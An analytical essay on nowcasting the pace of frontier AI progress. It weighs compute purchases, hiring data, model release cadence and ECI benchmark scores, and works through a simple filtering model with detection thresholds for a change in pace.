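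These five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about 10–15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A lab can therefore increase its compute much faster than chip production grows for a while, by renting chips previously used for other work. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and an analyst watching only global chip sales would have badly underestimated that growth.

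### Why compute does not determine capability

Even an exact count of a lab's chips would not show how the lab uses them. Some chips serve customers, some run experiments, and some carry out the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

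The estimates for the two Chinese companies were possible only because both had disclosed their research spending when they went public. They are also less precise than they look. Without MiniMax's video models, its share would be about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. The shares also measure spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the calculations is probably higher.

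Even the direction in which these shares are moving is hard to guess. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so serving customers made up about 40% of the total. Downing reports that it made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, even though revenue had risen fourteenfold from the first half of 2025. The two figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that an outsider who expected revenue growth to raise the share would have had the direction wrong.

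Suppose that a lab has exactly 1 million H100-equivalents, and that an analyst wants to know how much compute went into its final training runs over a year. The cases above suggest that research takes 50–70% of the total and final runs take 10–23% of that:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Known stock of chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share used for research | 50% | 70% |
| Final runs' share of research | 10% | 23% |
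| Average compute used for final runs | 50,000 | 161,000 |

Even when the number of chips is known exactly, the estimates span a 3.2-fold range. The range is wider for the size of the largest run, because the lab might have trained one big model or four equal ones. Allowing for four equal models lowers the bottom of the range to 12,500 and widens it to nearly thirteenfold.

The low ends of both shares are unlikely to occur together, so multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range a little. If the two errors are independent, the squares of the logarithms of the ranges add: √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 2.3)²) = 0.90, which is a 2.5-fold range. Adding as much uncertainty about the chips as in the estimate for OpenAI widens the range only to 2.9-fold. An exact count of the chips would therefore improve the estimate much less than a single reliable figure for how the lab divides its compute.

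Algorithms are the other missing piece. Labs keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Effective compute is the amount that a training run would have needed to produce the same model with the methods of some fixed earlier date. If the sixfold rate holds,

effective compute = actual compute × 6ᵗ

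where t is the number of years since that date. A lab that uses the same amount of compute for two years in a row still increases its effective compute sixfold. If it also uses four times as many calculations, effective compute rises 24-fold, and more than half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from algorithms, which chip data don't capture.

The sixfold figure is an average over released models, but a nowcaster needs the current rate inside a particular lab. Errors in that rate compound. Over two years, a sixfold annual gain multiplies effective compute by 36, a threefold gain by 9, and a tenfold gain by 100. At the sixfold rate, the 3.2-fold range in the worked example equals about eight months of algorithmic progress, and the thirteenfold range about 17 months.

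Until 2025, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5 broke this pattern. GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 and was more capable, so ranking the two by training compute would have put the less capable model first.

Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because labs run experiments to find better algorithms. A lab that moves chips from final training runs to experiments may slow its next release and speed up the one after. Companies behind the frontier can run fewer experiments by copying what already works. Denain and Wu expected such companies to use a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so their three cases are weak evidence either way.

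More compute can also improve a finished model, since reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer. H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the capacity to run models, which depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

### Hiring

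Job advertisements are the earliest hiring signal, and labs post them on public careers pages that a program can copy every day. The obvious measure is the number of open positions, but that number depends on two things:

open positions = new positions per month × months each stays open

A lab that advertises 50 jobs a month and fills each in two months has 100 open positions. If competition for researchers increases and each job takes four months to fill, the number of open positions doubles to 200, even though the lab is hiring no faster. A doubling in open positions could therefore mean that the lab has become more ambitious or that it is struggling to recruit.

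Counts of job advertisements can misstate how many people a lab is hiring. A lab may list one job separately in San Francisco, London and New York, or leave a general advertisement up for years to collect applications. It may also hire twenty engineers through one listing. Matching the text of advertisements removes many duplicates but can merge separate jobs. Labs often approach the most sought-after researchers directly, so the most important hires may never be advertised.

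Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show who has taken a job, so a nowcaster can use them to estimate a lab's headcount and follow moves between labs. But people often update their profiles months after a move, and some researchers have no profile. Data for the most recent months will therefore always look incomplete, like the ragged edge of economic data. A nowcaster could correct for late updates by measuring how many moves were added late in earlier months, provided that people's updating habits stayed the same.

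Official headcounts are more reliable, but Alphabet and Meta publish them for the whole company, and their AI labs are a small part of it. Spending on staff isn't always available either. For example, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff spending from its other costs for 2025.

Analysts also need to break a headcount down by type of work, but job titles are little help because OpenAI and Anthropic both call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Even a full job description may not show whether a role is about safety or capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially useful. Someone who builds tests for dangerous abilities may also be building the tests that guide the next training run. An analyst has to put such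 people in one category, count them in both or divide them by an arbitrary rule, and the choice can easily change the trend. Safety staffing can still be a warning sign when a lab has made a specific promise about it.

Moves between labs get a lot of attention because researchers can bring unpublished knowledge with them, but the effect of these moves on progress is hard to see. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals for its new Superintelligence Labs, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest ECI scores. One case can't show that such hiring doesn't work, and Meta might have done worse without it, but a nowcast that treated the hires as a sign that Meta would soon take the lead would have been wrong so far.

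Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of research effort because AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI's own figures on its researchers' use of AI document this change. If AI tools make engineers 1.6 times as productive, as the Redwood Research author guessed, a lab with 1,000 engineers gains the equivalent of 600 more without hiring anyone. That extra labor runs on chips, so it shows up in compute data, if at all, as part of the research share that outsiders can't see. Eventually a lab might hire fewer people because its AI systems can replace them, in which case falling headcount would accompany faster progress.

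No published study appears to have tested whether labs' job advertisements, headcounts or staff moves predict the capability of their later models or the quality of their later safety work. Whittlestone and Clark argued for tracking talent but did not test whether it predicts either. A test is feasible because web archives keep old copies of careers pages, which would show what a lab was advertising on a given date. Nearly all frontier labs grew while their models improved, so the test would have to check whether unusually fast hiring preceded unusually fast progress. It would have very few cases, because there are only a handful of frontier labs, with a few years of history.

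### Which signal comes first

Compute purchases have a longer measurable lead over model releases than hiring does. Denain and Wu assume that a model comes out about a quarter after the lab uses the compute. On that assumption, an order placed 12 to 18 months before the capacity arrives comes at least 15 to 21 months before the release. A chip sale would precede the release by roughly five to nine months. These figures estimate when new hardware could first affect a public model, but a lab may take much longer to use it well.

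Compute data are good evidence about the largest training run a lab could carry out, because no lab can use chips it doesn't have access to. They are only moderate evidence about how capable its next model will be, and weak evidence about whether progress has sped up this quarter. Nobody appears to have tested whether purchase data recorded at the time predict capability measured later.

A rough check on the five labs suggests that compute rankings may not show which lab will lead. Anthropic was third in Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet Claude Fable 5 took the top ECI score six months later. Anthropic was adding compute quickly in those months, so the year-end ranking may already have been out of date, but a nowcaster would have had the same problem with late data.

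Hiring might lead capability by a year or more, because a lab has to fill the job, wait for the new researcher to become productive and then train a model with the results. This is a guess, and the lead would be different for a chip designer and for someone who joins a week before a training run. Until someone has tested hiring data, they deserve a small weight at most in a nowcast. They probably show a lab's direction better than its pace. For example, a cluster of advertisements for robotics engineers is decent evidence that a lab intends to work on robots, even if many of the advertisements are duplicates.

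## What the timing of model releases reveals

Release dates are the easiest signal to collect, because labs announce their launches and a few years of dates fit in a small spreadsheet. It is less obvious what the dates measure. How often a lab releases models (its release cadence) depends on which releases an analyst counts.

### Any release, flagships or records

Epoch AI's list of models with ECI scores gives three very different intervals for the same ten months, from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026:

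| What counts as a release | Dates | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any model on the list | 47 | 7 days |
| A new version of the top model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 12 | 28 days |
| A new record ECI score | 8 | 44 days |

The interval between consecutive releases depends mostly on how many labs there are. If six labs each release a model every six weeks, a new model comes out every week on average, and a seventh lab shortens the interval even if nobody works faster.

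An analyst who looks at one lab at a time can avoid this by counting only flagships, meaning the lab's top models, but must decide which models qualify. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) put Meta's rate at zero for the year to June 2026 because, by its count, Meta had shipped no frontier model since April 2025. Yet Epoch AI's list includes Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, with about the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Labs release so few flagships that one such decision can determine whether a lab appears to have stopped releasing them.

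New records need less judgement, but they are sensitive to noise. Three of the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 beat the previous record by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Without those three, the average interval between records rises from 53 days to 65.

A model's release date can depend on the country and the product. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU relative to the United States. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers in both places got access at the same time. An analyst comparing release dates therefore has to use the same country and product throughout.

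Waiting times are another trap. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis and then run it on the next model to come out. From a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, they would have waited 14.5 days on average. That isn't the interval between releases, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one:

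average wait = average of the squared gaps ÷ (2 × average gap)

With one gap of 10 days and one of 50, the average gap is 30 days and the average wait is about 22. If both gaps were 30 days, the average wait would be 15. An average wait of 14.5 days therefore implies an average gap of at most 29 days, and a shorter one if the gaps were uneven.

### Why cadence is not pace

Suppose two labs both start the year with a model that scores 150 and end it with one that scores 162. Lab A makes the whole gain in a single release on 31 December. Lab B releases a model at the end of every quarter, each 3 points better than the last. Lab B's cadence is four times as high, but the two labs improved at the same pace, because

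pace = gain per release ÷ interval between releases

From September 2024 to August 2025, a new ECI record came every 66 days on average and added 2.7 points. From then until June 2026, one came every 44 days and added 1.8 points. Records came 50% more often, but the record score rose by about 15 points a year in both periods. The scores are not precise enough to justify so close a match, so some of it is luck. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto gives shorter gaps much weight only if the gain per release holds steady, which it did not here.

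Frequent releases can also distort a measure of capability. If an analyst records the best score available on each day, Lab A averages 150 over the year and Lab B averages 154.5. Epoch AI instead interpolates daily scores along straight lines between consecutive record-setting releases. Lab A's line runs from 150 to 162, and Lab B's four shorter lines follow the same path, so both labs average 156. Epoch AI's main conclusions about acceleration held with or without this interpolation.

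Interpolation works well for history but poorly for a nowcast, because it needs the next release as an endpoint. An analyst following Lab A in November would not yet have that endpoint, so the lab would seem to still be at 150. If the lab had improved steadily, its internal model would already be at about 160.

### How often labs beat their own best scores

The most systematic measurement of cadence comes from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which needed a realistic delay for publishing scores on private benchmarks in its simulation of labs, customers and regulators. The paper uses results from Epoch AI's archive for eight labs and 24 benchmarks. For each lab and benchmark, it averages the gaps between the dates on which the lab beat its own previous best, leaving out any pair with fewer than two such advances.

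They also dropped four benchmarks. Aider-Polyglot, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 receive several entries a month, many of them variants of one model or resubmissions by outsiders, which would make labs look faster than they are. LiveBench changes continuously by design. For three saturated benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K and BBH), they ignored everything after the last world record, because labs near the maximum score have little room to improve and would look too slow.

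On the remaining 20 benchmarks, the typical interval was 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the area of capability. The researchers also gave separate figures for the five labs that had held the overall lead at some point since 2023:

| Lab | Benchmarks | Median interval (months) | Mean interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 8 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
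| Google | 17 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 9 | 4.75 | 5.21 |

Of the five labs, OpenAI is the fastest by median interval but the second slowest by mean, because a few of its intervals were very long. Anyone who ranks labs by cadence should probably check both. Meta's and xAI's figures are based on about half as many benchmarks as the others'.

These intervals weight an advance of a tenth of a point the same as one of twenty points. They also leave out an advance if nobody ran the new model on that benchmark. A three-month figure was good enough for a simulation that moves in monthly steps, but it is not an estimate of the pace of progress.

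### Theories of when to release

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) tries to explain why labs alternate between quiet periods, small updates and occasional big launches. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a costly change later. Keeping that option open can be valuable under uncertainty, so a firm may wait even when changing now would be an improvement.

In Buhai's theory, a firm privately observes its own technical and reputational condition, a number that drifts up and down at random. While the number stays between two limits, the firm does nothing. At the lower limit it makes a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, such as fine-tuning or a price cut. At the upper limit it makes a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo. Each change moves the number to a fixed target. The firm acts at the point where

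value at the limit = value at the target − cost of the change

so an expensive change has to promise a larger gain before it is worth making. The firm also controls how often it publishes evidence about performance and safety. Close to a limit, its best policy is a short silence, which stops random news from moving public opinion just as it is deciding whether to act.

Buhai derives several predictions and states what would refute each. A lab should publish less before a major release and then a great deal at once. Patches should bunch up after a major release but not before it. Scores should settle at two levels, one after patches and another after pivots. Debt should not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse. Steady or rising publication before major releases, for instance, would count against the idea that labs choose to stay silent.

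Buhai specified the statistical tests but left the data collection to later work. OpenAI's releases loosely fit the prediction about patches if smaller versions count as patches. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano came 12 days after GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Instant came 12 days after GPT-5.5. But an ordinary product plan would produce the same pattern.

If the prediction about silence held, a drop in a lab's publications could warn a nowcaster that a major release was near. But the theory assumes that outsiders can see when a firm has stopped publishing, whereas a real lab can stop without announcing it. The theory also models only one firm, so it can't explain how labs respond to one another.

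*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two firms developing models that improve with time, where the first to release gets the larger share of the market. In the main numerical example, a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40. With a rival, and 70% of the market going to whichever firm releases first, the predicted release time falls to 0.38. Qi concludes that both firms release at that moment, so launches should cluster.

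The clustering doesn't follow from the example's numbers. If both firms release at 0.38, each earns about 0.15. A firm that lets its rival release first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, even with only 30% of the market. Each firm would rather wait than release alongside the other, so the launches would be far apart. The paper is marked preliminary. Its argument that rivalry brings the first launch forward doesn't depend on clustering.

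Qi cites four frontier launches within six days in November 2025 as evidence. But the paper's dates span a week, from 17 November for Grok 4.1 to 24 November for Claude Opus 4.5, and the first date it gives for GPT-5.1 is 12 November. More importantly, Qi picked out the cluster after seeing it, and some weeks are bound to be crowded in several years of frequent releases.

### Do labs time launches to match their rivals'?

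An event study measures whether something unusual happens around a set of dates. Economists have run event studies around model launches. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 frontier releases, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compiles dates for 47 launches to study their effects. Both take the dates as given. No event study of the launch dates themselves seems to have been published.

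On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Epoch AI's list has two more same-day launches among the five labs in the table above between 1 January and 13 August 2026: Anthropic and xAI on 17 February, and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July.

Whether three is a lot depends on how many to expect by chance. For two labs with independent schedules,

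expected same-day launches = launch dates of lab 1 × launch dates of lab 2 ÷ number of possible days

OpenAI had 6 launch dates in that period and Anthropic had 7, so they should coincide 6 × 7 ÷ 225 = 0.19 times. Adding up all ten pairs of labs gives 1.2. But labs don't choose days at random. None of the 26 launch dates fell on a weekend or a Monday, and 20 were Tuesdays or Thursdays. There were also no launches in the first weeks of January. The baseline rises as it takes these habits into account:

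| Assumption about launch days | Expected same-day launches |
|---|---|
| Any day is equally likely | 1.2 |
| Any weekday is equally likely | 1.6 |
| Each lab keeps its own mix of weekdays | 2.4 |
| The same, leaving out 1–26 January | 2.7 |
| Actual number | 3 |

Three same-day launches are therefore about what chance would produce, but this doesn't show that the labs ignore one another. With so few launches overall, it would take about six same-day ones to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, so the test would detect only a strong tendency to launch together. The launches on 5 February may well have been deliberately timed, because they came in the same minute, which is harder to explain by chance than the same day unless both labs normally launch at the same hour.

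A proper study would fix its time window in advance, perhaps three days on either side of a launch. It could then shift each lab's whole calendar by a random number of weeks, up to six in either direction, count how often launches from different labs fall within that window, and repeat this thousands of times. Shifting by whole weeks preserves the weekdays each lab usually launches on and the intervals between its launches. Keeping the shifts short also preserves the effect of slower influences that all labs share. For example, a new generation of chips could lead several labs to finish training in the same season without reacting to each other.

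The study could leave out launches at conferences, which fix a date long in advance and may attract several companies. It could also leave out any launch whose date a lab had announced before its rival's plans were known. Unannounced plans are the hardest problem, because a lab may have settled on a date months earlier, and only its internal records would show whether it brought the launch forward.

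The study should also analyze each pair of labs separately, for example by testing whether Google launches more often in the week after an OpenAI launch than in the week before one. Pooling the labs would hide any difference, because whenever one lab launches two days after a rival, the rival has launched two days before it.

### What cadence adds to benchmark scores

If an analyst already has benchmark scores and their dates, counting releases adds almost nothing to an estimate of past pace. The scores already include the gain from each release, and the count shows only how many releases the lab spread the total gain across. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing flagship models faster by mid-2026. It discussed whether AI was helping to build its successors, but conceded that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

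Cadence is more useful for judging how out of date the latest score is. At 15 points of progress a year, the latest score is just under 2 points behind at the end of a 44-day gap between records, and could be more than 7 points behind after six months. A nowcast should therefore become less certain with every week without a release. Forecasters shouldn't assume that a gap means a slowdown, because outsiders can't tell whether a lab is stuck, is preparing a large step, or has delayed or shelved a finished model.

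## Combining the signals in one model

A small nowcast of frontier AI can start from two hidden quantities. One is the capability of the best released model, C, in ECI points. The other is the pace at which C is rising, g, in points a year. C leaves out unreleased models because outsiders have no scores for them. Two equations describe how C and g change each month:

C this month = C last month + g ÷ 12 + u

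g this month = g last month + v

Here u is a one-off jump in capability and v is a lasting change of pace. Whoever builds the nowcast has to decide how large each usually is. If both are always zero, the nowcast is a straight line through the scores.

Each public signal needs a link to C or g, with a lag and an error:

| Series | Link | Lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Measure C directly | Days or weeks after a release | About 2 points for a new record |
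| Compute | Raises C five to nine months after a chip sale | Weeks after the quarter ends | About a threefold range for a lab's final training runs |
| Hiring | May raise g a year or more later | Days for job advertisements, months for profiles | Unknown |
| Release dates | Determine when anyone can measure C | None | Small for the date, large for which releases count |

### What a new release would do

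Suppose three months have passed since the last useful score. At that point the nowcast put the pace at 14 points a year, with a typical error of 4, and its estimate of C had a typical error of 1.5 points. (Typical errors here are standard deviations.) The predicted value of C has since risen by 3.5 points. It has also become less certain, because any error in the pace has had a quarter of a year to build up:

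variance of C = 1.5² + (0.25 × 4)² = 3.25

A new score with a typical error of 2 points has an error variance of 4. Ignoring any jumps during the quarter, the Kalman filter gives these weights:

weight for C = 3.25 ÷ (3.25 + 4) = 0.45

weight for g = (0.25 × 4²) ÷ (3.25 + 4) = 0.55

The weight for g is above zero because a nowcast that underestimates the pace will by now also underestimate C. A high score is therefore evidence about both.

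Now suppose the pace did double three months ago, and the new model scores exactly 3.5 points above the prediction. The estimate of C rises by 1.6 points. The estimated pace rises only from 14 to 15.9, although the true pace is 28, and its typical error falls only from 4 to 3.7. A single release is therefore poor evidence about pace, even though it is good evidence about capability.

The error in C grows between records, which can be far apart. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023. Scores from weaker models can provide some information between records if the nowcast also estimates how far each lab is behind the leader.

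The basic filter also skips missing releases as if they occurred at random. This is reasonable for official statistics, which agencies publish on a fixed calendar whatever the figures are, but labs choose when to release. A lab may hold back a disappointing model, or keep a very strong one for its own research, so a gap can be evidence about its progress.

### What a chip-sales figure would do

Converting compute into capability requires an exchange rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates one from three families of Meta's Llama models, because all the models in a family used the same training methods:

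capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The term b measures the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, and one unit of capability is about 24 ECI points, so doubling the training compute adds about 2.8 ECI points (0.168 × ln 2 × 24). The three families' values of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so a doubling adds 2.0 to 3.3 points depending on the family.

World sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. If sales come in 15% above the nowcast's prediction, the total stock is only 3% larger than expected. If training runs grow in proportion, then two or three quarters from now C will be 0.168 × ln 1.03 × 24 = 0.12 points higher than predicted, or about three days of progress. Even sales at twice the predicted level would add only 0.7 points.

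The estimate of C today shouldn't change, because the new chips haven't trained anything yet. It could change if labs ordered more chips whenever their internal results were good, but nobody has measured that link. News about a single lab could matter more, because a lab that quadruples its training compute should gain about 5.5 points from compute alone.

Hiring should have a weight of zero in this nowcast until someone tests it.

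### The conditions that GDP meets

| Condition | US GDP | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of history | More than 160 quarters since 1985 | About 15 quarters since GPT-4 |
| Independent series | 35 in the New York Fed's model, covering different parts of the economy | Many benchmarks, but few independent sources |
| Stable relationships | Usually, with exceptions such as 2020 and early 2025 | Changed in 2024, perhaps again since |
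| Target published later | About four weeks after the quarter | None |

The short history is a bigger problem than the number of quarters suggests, because the pace of AI progress has clearly changed only once since 2023. Economists learn how strongly each series moves with GDP by watching them rise and fall together through several recessions. For AI, there is only one case that shows what compute, hiring or revenue do when the pace changes. In the other quarters they all grew, and any two growing series look related. Earlier data helps little. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index to December 2021 but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

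Independent series are also hard to find. Capital spending, chip sales and new data centres are largely the same money at different stages. A factor model that included all three would probably find a strong common factor, but that factor would measure construction.

Revenue is a natural candidate for a fifth series, and it shows how a relationship can shift unnoticed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts frontier companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Growth in the total would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth rate had changed, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share was rising. A factor model would treat the higher total as news about the whole industry.

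### Substitutes for the official figure

The biggest difference from nowcasting GDP is that there is no target to fit the weights to or check the results against. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

The most practical substitute is the ECI itself, re-estimated about a year later. Early scores rest on few benchmarks, and later results improve them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* contains an older vintage of the index, with models up to December 2025, which can be compared with Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

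| AI model | Older vintage (90% interval) | September 2026 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.4 (130.8–138.0) | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) |

The revisions are modest. Among the 11 highest-scoring models in the older vintage, excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed, the average change was 0.6 points and the largest was 1.3, or about five weeks of progress. The revisions still moved GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which had led by two points. The intervals narrowed considerably, so a nowcaster working at the time faced much more uncertainty than the current figures show.

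Re-estimated scores are a reasonable target for C, but they are partly circular because the later estimate reuses many of the results that went into the earlier one. If the benchmarks overrepresent coding, both estimates will have the same bias. A nowcast could therefore predict revisions to the ECI very well and still be wrong about capability. A better check would be to build new benchmarks on neglected kinds of work and run them on the old models while those are still available.

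Labs' own disclosures could fill a different gap, since they sometimes cover models that outsiders can't test. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic that progress there had about doubled. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. This estimate is very close to what a nowcaster would want as a target, but it comes from a single assessment of one lab rather than a series.

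Disclosures can also be weak evidence even about the lab that makes them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Disclosures are probably more useful as occasional checks than as a target for fitting the combined model's weights. To serve as a target, they would have to answer the same questions on the same dates at every lab, whether or not the answers were flattering.

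### How long a doubled pace would take to detect

If the pace doubled, ECI scores would rise by 7 points in three months instead of 3.5. The extra 3.5 points would be smaller than the 90% interval around a single score such as o1-mini's, which spans 5 points.

An analyst can do better by comparing a new record with the trend through all the earlier ones. The 13 record-setting reasoning models are typically only 1.2 points from their trend line. This is less than their separate intervals would imply, probably because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and so share some of their errors. Those shared errors cancel out when the models are compared with each other, but if new benchmarks raise or lower the scores of all the latest models together, neither this comparison nor testing more models removes the error.

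Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record, which allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the trend line. For 10 September 2026, three months after Claude Fable 5, the interval ran from 162.2 to 171.2, with the trend line at 165.6. If the trend had not changed, a record on that date would have had about a 5% chance of landing more than 5.6 points above the line, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.4 points on the upper side.

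If errors follow a normal distribution of that size, the trade between speed and false alarms looks like this:

| Chance of a false alarm | Points above trend needed | Doubling detected after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 57% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 27% | 66% | 93% |
| 1% | 7.9 | 10% | 39% | 78% |

An analyst who wants a better-than-even chance of catching a doubling within three months has to accept a false-alarm rate of more than 15% per test. A monitor would repeat the test at every new record, recently about eight times a year. If the errors were independent, even a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce at least one false alarm in 34% of years with no change. The errors aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Epoch AI's simulation showed a similar tradeoff, with quick detection but frequent false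 alarms.

The November 2026 record is a real test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November. The upper end of Epoch AI's prediction interval for that date, calculated from its September data, was 173.9. If the pace had doubled when Claude Fable 5 was released in June, the trend would have reached 173.8.

A score of 174 is about four times as likely under that doubling as under the old trend. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 10% should therefore raise it to about 30%. Even 30% is generous, because the start date and size of the acceleration were chosen after seeing the score. A one-off jump would also explain the result. As a partial cross-check, a doubled ECI pace should make METR's time horizons double about every two months, whereas METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. However, an estimate fitted to a longer period would be slow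 to reflect a change that began in June.

### Reasoning models and other breaks

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the only large break available for testing these ideas. Epoch AI's trend for earlier models gives a 90% interval of about 127 to 138 for that month. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which is inside the interval and would not have raised an alarm. The next, o1, scored 142.7 in December, above that month's upper limit of 139.2, so an analyst watching for scores above the interval would have noticed the break after three months. But the interval comes from data published long afterwards, and one calculated at the time would have been wider.

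Even with hindsight, estimates of when the break happened differ by up to eight months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put it in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to 15, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a fit in which the faster trend began in February or March 2024, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on it. Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, or a few noisy scores may have shifted the estimated date.

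A nowcast whose trend can change over time would eventually adjust to a new pace, whatever caused it, and would adjust faster if it allowed for larger changes. In the worked example, the pace had a typical error of 4 points a year, and a surprise of 3.5 points raised it from 14 to 16. With a typical error of 10, the same surprise would raise it to 21. The looser version would catch a real doubling much sooner, but its pace would also rise by 4 points a year whenever a score happened to be 2 points too high. Only one clear change of pace is on record, which isn't enough to tell which version is right.

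The nowcast also has to separate a jump from a change of pace, which look identical in a single score. Both happened in 2024. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models, and it was also steeper. It takes scores from later releases to tell how much of such a gap is a jump.

Letting the trend change can't correct for a link that no longer holds. Reasoning models improve when they use more compute while answering, and a training compute series doesn't include that compute. The k from the Llama models might be wrong for reasoning models, and the resulting error would end up in the nowcast's estimate of C or g. The model could in principle let k drift as well, but 13 records are too few to estimate many drifting quantities.

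Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues list several changes that economists made to their nowcasting models after the pandemic, such as leaving out the pandemic months or giving extreme observations less weight. These methods make sense when the extreme event is temporary and the user wants to know about normal times. They are not much help with AI, because an extreme score may be the start of the change the user is looking for, and a nowcast that discounts it would be slower to respond.

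### When the extra machinery would pay

The obvious alternative to the full nowcast is a trend line through the scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe trend extrapolation as probably the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and very effective despite its simplicity. Anyone can check a trend line, and Epoch AI's version already comes with a prediction interval. The full nowcast improves on it only if the other series contain information that the scores don't.

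At the moment they add little. Suppose that the trend alone has a typical error of 3.4 points and that a separate estimate from compute has one of 5. Combining them reduces the error to

1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 3.4² + 1 ÷ 5²) = 2.8 points

This assumes independent errors and a good compute estimate. The second assumption is doubtful because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms alone could add between about 2 and 12 ECI points a year. With an error of 2.8 points, an analyst who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would have an even chance of detecting a doubled pace after 4 months instead of 4.8.

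Showing that the full nowcast was better than the trend line would also take a long time. If the nowcast came closer on 60% of new records, an analyst would need about 150 records to have an 80% chance of ruling out luck at the usual 5% level. At eight records a year, that would take 19 years. If it came closer on 70%, the analyst would need about 37 records, which would take between four and five years.

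A dashboard needs no weights, which helps when nobody knows what the weights should be. It also shows when signals disagree, such as when the ECI jumps while time horizons stay on trend, which a single combined number would hide. However, nobody can score a dashboard's accuracy afterwards.

Expert judgment is most valuable when old relationships in the data change, because a person who reads that a lab has introduced a new training method can anticipate the change. But Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, that the best forecasters are not AI experts, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

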